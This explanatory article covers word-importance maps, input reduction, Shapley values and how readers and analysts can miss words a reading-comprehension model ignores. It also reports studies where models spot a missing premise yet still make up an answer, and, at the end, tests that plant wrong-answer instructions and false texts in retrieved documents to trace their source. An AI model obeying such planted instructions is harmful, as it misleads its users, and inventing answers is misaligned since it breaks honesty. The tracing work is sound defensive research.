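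The table system kept half its accuracy with just five words, one of them a marker for a match between the question and the table. Filler phrases built from influential words cut accuracy to 3.3%, while those built from low-scoring words cut it to 27.1%.

The results for passages are the most relevant to the Broncos question because they come from SQuAD and involve neglected names. Mudrakarta and colleagues reused misleading sentences that earlier researchers had added to SQuAD passages. In a question about what happened "after Super Bowl XXIV", "Super" had a low score, and an added sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer. In a question about Victoria's economic rank in Australia, "Australia" had a high score. An added sentence about New Zealand did not change the model's answer, but a version that kept the word "Australia" did.

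They tested this pattern on 1,000 added sentences, 508 of which fooled the model. When the sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, 63% of attempts failed, compared with 40% in the remaining cases. The scores therefore helped predict which changes the model would overlook, although many attempts did not fit the pattern.

The image maps omit the worst cases, the questions whose wording mattered least. Mudrakarta and colleagues left out questions that the system answered the same way when given no question at all, because integrated gradients are uninformative when the baseline and the full input lead to the same prediction. An analyst could still compute leave-one-out scores for these questions, since that method does not need an empty question for comparison.

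### Whether readers notice

Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest showing importance maps to ordinary users, who could see which words a system had ignored and decide whether to trust its answer. Whether this helps them depends on how they read the maps.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 shaded sentences each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shading was random, so any pattern in the ratings that the shading didn't explain had to come from the readers. Shading had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but word length and sentence length also influenced them. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings too, which suggests that people were partly rating how important the word seemed to them rather than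 to the model.

Someone who makes this substitution could see an unshaded "Broncos" and assume that the model had used it. However, the evidence for the effect of sentiment is limited, because the effect did not reappear when Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with integrated gradients. The effect of word length appeared in all three of their studies, but replacing the shading with bar charts removed it.

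Some readers did interpret missing colour correctly. One participant gave an unshaded surname the lowest rating and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". But the researchers had pointed to a word and asked about it, so participants never had to find a neglected word themselves.

Shading on nearby words can also mislead. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar study with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. A strongly shaded word sometimes made the word beside it seem more important and sometimes less, and the effect was different when the two formed a phrase such as "New York". The pattern also differed between random shading and real attribution scores, so the results can't be used to predict how people would misread a given map. Jacovi and colleagues describe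 the study as proof only that such effects exist.

The most direct evidence that highlights draw attention away from everything else comes from images. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, asked people to look for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds, with help from a simulated AI. The AI always indicated whether it had found a fault, and in half of the trials it also drew a box around the supposed location. In the second of two 30-person experiments, a correctly placed box reduced errors from 32.7% to 1.9%, while a misplaced box raised them from 29.3% to 54.1%.

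Eye tracking showed why, as participants spent only 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when a box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box. They looked at the actual fault in 53.6% of trials, down from 74.9%. The first experiment included easier faults and found a smaller effect, with errors rising from 17.2% to 27.4%. Müller and colleagues' participants were judging chocolate and had five seconds per picture. A developer with a short question and plenty of time may do better, but has a harder task because an unshaded word doesn't look wrong the way a cracked chocolate bar does.

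Legal experts raised a similar worry about a tool that fades less important words. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports that their main concern was missing something important, because small words can change the meaning of a text.

### Looking for a fault nobody has named

People may also need to know what fault they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on irrelevant features, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. Attribution maps highlighted the tag in images that contained it, but gave little sign of a fault in the model when the tag was absent. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for normal models that did not rely on it.

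In their study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two groups about the possible irrelevant features. Uninformed participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw attribution maps, so the maps made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Informed participants who saw attribution maps gave the faulty model a median of 3 and the normal one a median of 4. Only a method that tests for a concept named in advance led informed participants to reject the faulty model, with a median of 2.

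Adebayo and colleagues' faulty models used something they should have ignored, which a map can highlight. When a model ignores an essential word, no highlight marks the error, so it is probably harder to spot, though their study did not test this.

A more recent experiment shows that people can notice when an AI ignores something important if the explanation makes it visible. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether someone near railway tracks was in danger. The explanation consisted of five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If the AI had ignored the person's distance from the tracks, that distance varied across the pictures. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average rating was 48.5 when distance varied and 60.1 when it stayed the same. They also gave lower ratings when the person's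 direction or action varied.

They did not penalise the AI for relying on an irrelevant background, although the instructions had warned them that pictures could be too similar. The average ratings were 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which was not a statistically significant difference. Müller and Klausing suspect that people judge whether a feature matters to the task and overlook how the AI uses it. That habit would help a reader who sees an essential feature change from picture to picture, but it would not help much with an importance map, where a neglected word stays unshaded.

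These experiments suggest that most readers are unlikely to find an essential word that a text map has left unmarked without being prompted, though none of the experiments asked people to do this.

### Listing the essential words first

An analyst would list the essential words of the Broncos question before seeing the map, by reading the question with the passage and asking what would become unclear if each word were removed. This would give three words. Without "Where", the question would ask only whether the team practised. Without "Broncos", it could be about either team, and without "practice", it could be about the hotel. "Super Bowl" adds little, because the passage describes only one occasion. Writing the list first stops the analyst from deciding afterwards that an unshaded word wasn't important.

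The analyst then checks the listed words' numeric scores, since faint shading is hard to tell from none. It helps to estimate beforehand how large a score should be. With two practice sites to choose from, "Broncos" should score around 0.55, so −0.009 is far too low even if that estimate is rough. Where no estimate is possible, the analyst can compare the scores with those of words such as "the" and "for". An essential word that scores no higher than these needs a closer look.

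If an essential word has a negative score too large to be a rounding error, the model is more confident when the question is missing that word. If the answer is right, the model may have reached it for the wrong reason, as Neural Programmer did with the medal table. If the answer is wrong, the word may have been moving the model toward the right one.

Another word may carry the same information as the one removed, so a low score doesn't prove a fault in the model. It does justify further tests, such as changing "Broncos" to "Panthers" to see whether the answer changes.

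For a large dataset, an analyst can automate the comparison. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, compare the set *G* of features that people marked as important with the set *S* that a map highlights. Two of their measures are

ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|  and  saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|.

Suppose a map of the Broncos question highlighted only "Where" and "practice". Saliency coverage would be 2/2 because both highlighted words are on the list. Ground truth coverage would be 2/3 because "Broncos" is missing. A reader who only checks whether the highlighted words make sense is in effect relying on saliency coverage. Sorting a dataset by ground truth coverage, lowest first, would bring questions with neglected words to the top.

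Boggust and colleagues point out that when a prediction is correct and saliency coverage is high, part of the object may have been enough, such as a dog's face in a picture of a dog. This reading can be too generous for a question, since two of its three essential words may not be enough to determine the answer. The measures also require a cutoff for what counts as highlighted, and people have to mark the essential words. They also assume that the map is faithful, so that a mismatch between the highlighted and essential words reflects the model's behavior and not an error in the map.

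Language models can do some of the work of finding faults, but current tools look for faults other than neglected words. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose surface patterns that a text classifier may be exploiting, tests each one with minimal edits to the text, and keeps those whose removal changes the prediction. This could reveal what a model relies on in place of an essential word. But removing a neglected word does not change the prediction, so a filter of this kind would discard "Broncos".

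## Removing words until almost nothing is left

The removals in the Broncos example follow a procedure that works on any text. For each input, Feng and colleagues

1. run the model and note its prediction;
2. score every word and delete the one with the lowest score;
3. run the model on the rest. If the prediction stays the same, they return to step 2 and score the remaining words again. If it changes, they put the last word back and stop.

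The remaining words form the reduced input. On SQuAD, the model must select exactly the same span after each removal, so its accuracy on the reduced inputs is the same as on the originals. The stopping rule does not depend on the model's confidence, so confidence can fall, as it did when "Where" was removed from the Broncos question.

With real deletions, cutting a ten-word question down to one word takes 55 runs of the model. The gradient approximation avoids most of them.

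This version can stop too early. If deleting the lowest-scoring word changes the prediction, the search ends, even if the model could have lost a different word without any effect. To find the shortest possible inputs, Feng and colleagues added beam search, which follows several shortened versions at once and considers deleting any of the *k* lowest-scoring words. They chose a maximum of five because larger values gave similar results, and they lowered it as the text shrank. With *L* words left, the width is

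max(1, min(5, L − 3)).

A question of eight or more words has five candidates for deletion, a six-word question has three, and a question of four words or fewer has one.

Feng and colleagues shortened only part of each input. In reading comprehension, they removed words from the question and left the passage alone, so all the evidence for the answer was still there. This also makes the results easier to judge, because hardly any question makes sense with only one or two words, whereas two words from a film review, such as "truly awful", may be enough to tell whether the critic liked the film. The researchers also report similar results for film reviews and quiz questions, where the model receives a single text.

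### Down to one or two words

They tested three models on three tasks. The first was DrQA on SQuAD. The second was BiMPM on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). Each SNLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They removed words only from the hypothesis. The third model answered questions about images from the VQA dataset.

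With beam search, reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 for Nikola Tesla to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spends the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. DrQA correctly answers the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments", at a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cuts the question to the single word "did", DrQA gives the same answer with a higher confidence of 0.91.

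In an SNLI example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicts a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When the hypothesis is reduced to "dancing", the model still predicts a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706. But the premise says that the couple are dancing, so that word alone suggests entailment, if anything.

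### What people make of the reduced inputs

To check whether the reduced inputs were meaningless, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowdworkers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. The researchers also cut words at random from each original until it was as short as the reduced version, then asked people whether they preferred the reduced version or the randomly cut one.

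| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the official one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. The models got all of these examples right, with or without the removed words.

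The fall on SQuAD is strong evidence that people can no longer tell from the reduced questions what to look for. The SNLI results are less clear. If the reduced hypotheses had carried no information, people's guesses would have been unrelated to the true class, and their accuracies on the three classes would have added up to about 100%. The actual total was 141%, compared with 208% for the original hypotheses. Feng and colleagues' conclusion that reduced inputs cannot support any label is therefore too strong for SNLI, where even one or two words often gave people a useful hint.

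People's near-even split between the reduced and random versions is weaker evidence. When both versions are one or two words long, people may have little reason to prefer either, even if the words in the reduced version were far from random.

The reduced inputs often led a second model to the same predictions. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced hypotheses from each SNLI class to the Decomposable Attention Model, which has a different design. Its prediction matched the first model's for 122 of the 150 (81.3%), whereas random guessing among three classes would match about a third. The result therefore isn't just due to a quirk of one network, and the two models may have learned the same regularities from their training data.

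### When one keyword is enough

SQuAD's passages partly explain the results on that dataset. In *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) examined 800 questions, also with DrQA. They scored the words using LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. They then deleted words from the lowest score upwards to find the shortest question that still produced the right answer. They counted an answer as right if it shared at least one word with the official one, a looser standard than Feng and colleagues used.

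The model needed only one word to answer 32% of the questions. When "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" was cut to "type", the model still answered "sedimentary". Another 10% of the questions needed seven or more words. The model answered some questions wrongly in full but correctly after a few words were removed.

Basaj and colleagues point out that SQuAD passages are short and cover one topic. A passage about the rocks of the Grand Canyon will almost certainly mention only one "type", so a model can use that word to find the answer. DrQA's word-matching features make this easier.

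A person given the passage and only the word "type" might well give the same answer. If so, the passage already supplies what the missing words would have added, and the model is not wrong to keep its answer. The Tesla question is different because "did" does not point to anything in the passage. The Broncos question without its team name is also different.

An analyst can check whether the removed words were redundant by reading the shortened question with the passage and seeing if it still has only one reasonable answer. If it does, the words were redundant. If it has several reasonable answers or none, and the model is as confident as before, the model is ignoring something essential.

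However, a word's redundancy in one passage doesn't show that the model would use it in another. A model that uses the whole Grand Canyon question and a model that only ever uses the word "type" would give the same answers on this passage, but different answers on a passage that described two canyons.

Current models can also answer many reading-comprehension questions without seeing the passage. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tests this on RACE, a set of multiple-choice exam questions about passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 67.4% correctly, down from 96.3% with the passage, and Gemma 4 26B answered 48.2%, down from 91.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The options and general knowledge evidently narrow down the answer, much as a single-topic passage does in SQuAD.

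### How far prompts shrink today

Developers now shorten prompts for large language models mainly to save money and time. This has produced several new measurements of how much of a prompt can be removed before the model's output changes.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) is the closest work to input reduction. It applies delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug. Delta debugging splits the text into pieces and tests whether any piece alone gives the same result, then whether any piece can be removed. If no piece passes either test, it splits the text into smaller pieces and tries again, until no single remaining piece can be removed without changing the result. The method doesn't use importance scores, so misleading scores cannot affect it.

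The technique was applied to a 1,749-character worked example that showed models how to turn programming instructions into logical formulas. A shortened version counted as equivalent only if the model produced the same formulas as before on two test cases, and did so again when the test was repeated. Across six open models and two randomness settings, the technique removed an average of 65.3% of the characters, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, where only about 29 tokens remained. Explanations of how one instruction related to the next could be removed more easily than the labels and the lists of requirements.

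These remnants transferred less reliably than the reduced SNLI hypotheses. With randomness off, Alfageeh and colleagues tried each model's shortened example on the other five. In 22 of the 30 pairs, the second model produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. If the eight failures count as zero, the average is about 57%. The example shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b worked for no other model. Whether a piece of text is redundant therefore depends partly on the model. The study used only one worked example, so its percentages may not hold for other prompts.

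Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, report shortening prompts even further, but they let a language model rewrite the prompts instead of only deleting words. Their 60 prompts averaged 128 words and asked open-ended questions with a lot of background. The shortened prompts were 4% to 25% of their original length, depending on the method and the model. Answers to the shortened prompts had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 to the original answers on BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words.

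That sounds close, but BERTScore can stay high when a text has changed a great deal. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) deleted the half of the tokens that an attribution method ranked as most important, then had GPT-3.5 summarize the remaining text. A score for words shared with the reference summaries fell from 0.282 to 0.084, while BERTScore fell only from 0.889 to 0.850. Juston and colleagues themselves warn that BERTScore may miss nuances. Their results show that a few words can keep a model on the same subject, but not that the answer still meets every condition in the original prompt.

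The task also affects how much of a prompt can be removed without a large loss of accuracy. Raiyan and colleagues ranked tokens with BERT, a small separate model, and kept the top 80%. With one of their two ranking methods, Llama-3 70B's accuracy barely changed on sentiment classification (95.3% to 94.8%) or commonsense questions (87.4% to 86.2%). On mathematical problems, it fell from 91.9% to 66.9%, and to 23.1% when only half the tokens were kept.

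Raiyan and colleagues then kept only the 80% of tokens with the lowest scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking still answered 76% to 81% of the commonsense questions correctly, compared with 88% for the full text. They suspect that models had seen the test questions in training, but acknowledge that general knowledge, clues in the answer options or an ordinary ability to cope with missing words could also explain the result. The scores came from BERT, so a low score doesn't show that Gemini ignored the token.

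In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed words by grammatical class rather than by importance score. The table below gives GPT-5.4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The middle column shows the same rules applied to the Broncos question as an illustration.

| Words kept | Broncos question | GPT-5.4 on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| All | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 90.8% |
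| All except articles, prepositions and similar words | Where did Broncos practice Super Bowl? | 82.8% |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | did Broncos practice Super Bowl | 41.5% |
| Nouns and numbers | Broncos Super Bowl | 18.9% |
| First 15 nouns and numbers | Broncos Super Bowl | 1.1% |

These rules keep "Broncos" to the end and drop "Where" early, the reverse of what input reduction did with DrQA. Accuracy falls much faster than in the studies that searched for words a model could do without, and even removing function words lowers accuracy by eight points. The last figure exaggerates the effect of the missing words, because Adeyemi and colleagues also limited the response to 20 tokens at that level, which leaves little room for calculation.

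In their results for yes-or-no questions about passages, GPT-4o was right 5.7% of the time when only nouns and numbers were left in the prompt. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so most of its responses can't have contained a usable "yes" or "no". This is another difference from DrQA, which has to return a span from the passage whatever the question looks like. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether GPT-4o sensibly asked for the full question or gave a confused reply.

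### Deleting what the answer depends on

Most compression studies check whether the output stays the same after words are deleted, but not whether it should. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) determines in advance which deletions should matter. It uses 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations and asks the solver to translate new ones. The examples contain everything a solver needs.

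For each example, they counted the questions that require a word found in no other example. In a puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"), which two questions require, so deleting that example makes both unanswerable. In a puzzle about Abawiri, the words of the third example also occur in the first two, so deleting it makes no question unanswerable. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example that was necessary for answering some question.

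Majmudar and Filatova made two altered versions of each puzzle, one missing a random example and one missing the example that the most questions depended on. They told GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to use only the examples given and to write "N/A" for any question they could not answer. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never switched from answering to abstaining, while Gemini did so on two and Claude on 21. Ten of Claude's 21 switches followed a random deletion and 11 a targeted one, so Claude was hardly more likely to abstain when the missing example mattered most.

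The models also kept most of their accuracy. After the targeted deletions, Gemini's average score on the puzzles it attempted fell from 74.7% to 70.4%, and GPT-5.4's from 43.3% to 41.5%. Small falls are expected because each deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions. More surprisingly, on 21 puzzles Gemini did at least as well as before after a deletion that it had judged, when shown the answer key, to make the puzzle unsolvable.

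This doesn't prove that Gemini ignored the examples. The puzzles are public, so it may have memorized some answers. It may also have inferred a missing word from related forms, which the count of whole words doesn't include. Some ties may be due to questions it had already got wrong before the deletion. When deleting an essential word leaves a language model's answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the word or drawn on outside knowledge.

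### Whether current models notice a gap

When a question lacks something essential, a language model that can reply freely would do better to ask for it, or say that it cannot answer, than to guess. Recent tests suggest that models do this less than half the time.

The test in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) comes closest to the Broncos question. Five models answered questions with and without the referent, the person or thing the question was about. Without the referent, they asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of prompts, and the rate was similar for all five. When they answered, their error rate was 52.0%, up from 39.1% with the referent. Overall, they answered roughly a third of the incomplete questions correctly and a third incorrectly.

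Models ask for missing information even less often in ordinary use. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analyzes 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant, more than half of which lacked critical information. Models asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Not every omission calls for a question, though. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) measures how vaguer requests affect the reports that AI research agents write. Leaving out the user's preferences usually did little harm, but leaving out limits on the scope or obscuring a technical term substantially lowered report quality for most agents.

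*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models ask for clarification less often when the prompt includes retrieved documents, whether or not the question is ambiguous. Having a text therefore seems to make the problem worse, and reading comprehension always supplies a passage, usually one containing something that looks like an answer.

Part of the trouble is that models notice that information is missing and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, examined the written reasoning of two open models on questions with missing premises. A model based on DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the problem in 45.3% of cases but declined to answer in only 18.6%. For a Qwen3 model, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a smaller Qwen3 model identified the missing premise in nearly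 four out of five cases but still made up an answer in 42.7% of those.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a question was answerable, and tested them on six open models. Probes trained on one of two passage-based datasets, SQuAD2.0 and MuSiQue, and tested on the other scored between 0.77 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out measures only changes in the output, so it could give an essential word a score near zero even if the model's internal activity reflects that the word is missing.

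Using such a probe to decide when a model should ask for clarification did not reliably improve its final answers, mainly because the models used the clarifications poorly. Instructions and training have worked better at getting models to abstain. When Gu and colleagues told their two models to check first whether all the necessary information was there, the abstention rates rose to 52.7% and 65.8%. Training the models to make this check before solving anything raised the rates to 88.5% and 72.4%. It also lowered the share of complete questions answered correctly, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3.

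Some gaps in a question are harder to notice than others. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, whose wording contains the competing readings, from requests that lack a needed fact and show no trace of it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tests models on 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, grouped by the kind of change. Several models did better with a missing number than with an altered qualifier or a weakened condition. A missing number tends to stop a calculation, but a question that has lost a qualifier can still look complete.

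## When removing one word at a time cannot reveal the problem

DrQA's neglect of "Broncos" showed up in the first round of scores, before any other word had been removed. Feng and colleagues warn that this won't always happen. A model may respond to an essential word in the full question and start to neglect it only after a few unimportant words are removed. The essential word then has a high leave-one-out score in the full question, and the importance map looks normal.

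### Ten versions out of 512

The Broncos question has nine words. Keeping or deleting each word gives 2⁹ = 512 possible versions, including an empty one. Leave-one-out runs the model on ten of them, the full question and the nine versions with one word missing. Two models with the same confidence on those ten versions get identical maps, even if they behave differently on the other 502. For a 20-word question, leave-one-out uses 21 of more than a million versions.

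In a neural network, the effect of removing one word usually depends on which other words are present, so the model's confidence on the ten versions doesn't generally determine its confidence on the rest. It would if each word added a fixed amount to the confidence, because the loss from deleting several words would then be the sum of their separate scores. Two invented cases show how interactions between words can mislead an analyst. In the first, a word looks neglected when it isn't, and in the second, real neglect is hidden.

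### Two words with the same information

Suppose the question gives the team's full name: "Where did the Denver Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Two models answer "Stanford University" with these confidences:

| Part of the name left in the question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Denver" and "Broncos" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Broncos" only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Denver" only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.90 |

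Model A's confidence depends on the team, which either word is enough to identify. Model B doesn't use the team. Both words have a leave-one-out score of zero in both models. An analyst who took these zeros as proof that a model ignores both words would be wrong about model A, whose confidence sensibly holds when the remaining word still identifies the team. Removing both words at once distinguishes the models, because confidence falls by 0.60 in model A and does not fall in model B.

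Two words can also hide each other's importance without carrying the same information, because confidence cannot rise above 1. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and two words each add 3 to z. Its confidence is 0.998 with both words, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. Each word therefore scores only 0.045, although removing both lowers confidence by 0.50. Measuring the fall in z (the log-odds of the answer) solves this problem because each word then scores 3 and the pair scores 6. It doesn't help with model A, where removing one word changes nothing on any scale.

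### Neglect that appears late

The second case uses the original question and treats "for the Super Bowl" as a single unit. A third invented model gives "Stanford University" as its answer to all four versions:

| Question | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.50 |
| Where did the Broncos practice? | 0.88 |
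| Where did the practice? | 0.92 |

The name scores 0.40 and the phrase 0.02, about what a careful reader would hope for, because the name identifies the team and the phrase adds little.

But the model doesn't need the name in the shorter question, "Where did the Broncos practice?", although a reader needs it just as much as before. Without the phrase, deleting the name raises the model's confidence from 0.88 to 0.92, and the model is most confident when the question doesn't mention a team. The phrase might make both practice sites look plausible, so that the model needs the name to choose between them. Without the phrase, the model might simply choose the place after "practiced at".

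Input reduction would expose this fault because it scores the remaining words again after each deletion. It would delete the phrase first, after which the name would score −0.04 and be deleted too. It would also distinguish model A from model B, because with "Denver" gone, "Broncos" would score 0.60 in model A and zero in model B. But input reduction follows only one sequence of deletions, or a few with beam search. Without beam search, it tries at most 45 of the 512 versions of a nine-word question, so it may miss a fault that appears only in the versions it doesn't try.

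### Shapley values

Shapley values are the best-known way to take more of these versions into account. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to words, imagine removing all the words under study and putting them back one at a time in a random order, noting how much the model's confidence changes as each one returns. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

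φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here *n* is the number of words, *v*(S) is the model's confidence when only the words in the set *S* are present, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out word *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come back before word *i*. Leave-one-out uses only the term where *S* contains all the other words.

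In model A, restoring "Denver" first raises confidence from 0.30 to 0.90, while restoring it second adds nothing. Its Shapley value is 0.30, the average of 0.60 and 0, and "Broncos" has the same value. In model B, both words have a Shapley value of zero. In the late neglect case, restoring the name changes confidence by −0.04 if the phrase is still missing and by 0.40 if the phrase is already back, so the name's Shapley value is 0.18.

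| Measure | Model A: "Denver", "Broncos" | Model B: "Denver", "Broncos" | Late neglect: name, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.02 |
| Shapley values | 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0 | 0.18, −0.20 |
| Fall when both are removed | 0.60 | 0 | −0.02 |

Shapley values therefore solve the first problem but not the second. In the late-neglect case, a map of them would still highlight the name. The phrase's value of −0.20 is odd, but it suggests a problem with the phrase, not that the model stops needing the name. Removing both parts together shows the fault directly.

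Like integrated gradients, Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's confidence with all the words and with none of them. Game theorists call this property efficiency. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that leave-one-out lacks efficiency, though it does give equal scores to words with the same effect in every combination and zero to a word that never has any effect. Leave-one-out scores add up to too much when an answer requires both of two words, and to too little when either one is enough.

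But a positive Shapley value doesn't mean that the model needs the word. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) illustrates this with two identical AI models, either of which can do a job alone. Each gets half the credit, although losing one of them would make no difference. The credit for each also shrinks as the number of duplicates grows. If the question identified the team in three equally good ways, each would get 0.20 in model A instead of 0.30. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a malware detector, where giving each feature an exact duplicate roughly halved the original features' credit without affecting the predictions.

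Computing both scores is therefore useful. A word with a leave-one-out score of zero and a clearly positive Shapley value probably has a substitute somewhere in the text. *ModelLens* (2026) compared the two scores for a system that recommends AI models for a given task. The model's name and its description each helped a lot alone but added little to each other, an overlap that the leave-one-out scores had hidden.

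Another option is to replace the average with the minimum, a feature's lowest contribution in any context. *MinShap* (2026) does this to decide which features a statistical model can do without. In the late-neglect case, the name's minimum is −0.04, so the model does not need the name in at least one version of the question. The analyst would still have to check that a reader needs it in that version. The minimum is zero for both model A and model B, so it can't distinguish them in the redundancy case.

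### A map that changes after one deletion

Feng and colleagues found a real case in which a word's leave-one-out score depended heavily on which other words were present. The passage says that Death Wish Coffee won a free commercial in a contest sponsored by QuickBooks, and the question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" Input reduction removes "contest" first and "QuickBooks" second. Just before it removes "QuickBooks", "advertisement" has the highest leave-one-out score of the remaining words. Just afterwards, "advertisement" has the lowest score, so input reduction removes it next.

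The passage mentions only one winner, so a reader could answer even "What company won?", and the model's behaviour up to this point may be reasonable. But an analyst who saw only the earlier map would have concluded that the model relied most on "advertisement", and that stopped being true once a word that had seemed unimportant was deleted.

Feng and colleagues describe this using two kinds of sensitivity. First-order sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when the input changes slightly, which is what gradients and leave-one-out scores measure. Second-order sensitivity is how much those scores change. Deleting "QuickBooks" barely affected the model's answer but changed which of the remaining words scored as important, so the model had low first-order sensitivity and high second-order sensitivity to the word.

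For deletions, the second-order effect of word *j* on word *i* is the score of *i* with *j* present, minus its score with *j* absent:

g(xᵢ | x) − g(xᵢ | x₋ⱼ) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x₋ⱼ) + f(x₋ᵢⱼ),

where *f* is the confidence in the original answer and x₋ᵢⱼ is the text without either word. This is a measure of the interaction between the two words, and it is the same whichever one comes first. It is −0.60 for "Denver" and "Broncos" in model A, zero in model B, and 0.44 for the name and the phrase in the late-neglect case. A negative interaction suggests redundancy. A positive one means that each word matters more when the other is present, which is often perfectly reasonable, as with "not" and "good" in a film review. Leave-one-out already supplies the first three terms, so an analyst who wants to check one suspicious pair needs just one more run.

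Earlier research on images had found that an attacker could alter a picture to change its heatmap but not the model's prediction, though the attacker had to search for the right alteration. Feng and colleagues got a similar shift just by deleting the least important word. They argue that heatmaps lead people to think of a prediction as a weighted sum of words, which is misleading for a model that combines words in more complicated ways.

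### Redundancy in prompts

Redundancy is a practical problem in prompts for large language models, which often contain several documents about the same subject. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different methods trace a wrong answer back to the texts that caused it.

One set of tests used long documents, each with an instruction to give a particular wrong answer inserted at five random places. The documents were split into 100-word passages, and each method had to pick out the passages that contained the instruction. The other set added five false texts per question to a database from which the system retrieved 50 texts. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows precision, the share of the texts a method picked that were planted.

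| Test | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Each text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in MuSiQue | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Instructions in NarrativeQA | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Instructions in QMSum | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| False texts in NQ | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| False texts in HotpotQA | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| False texts in MS-MARCO | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

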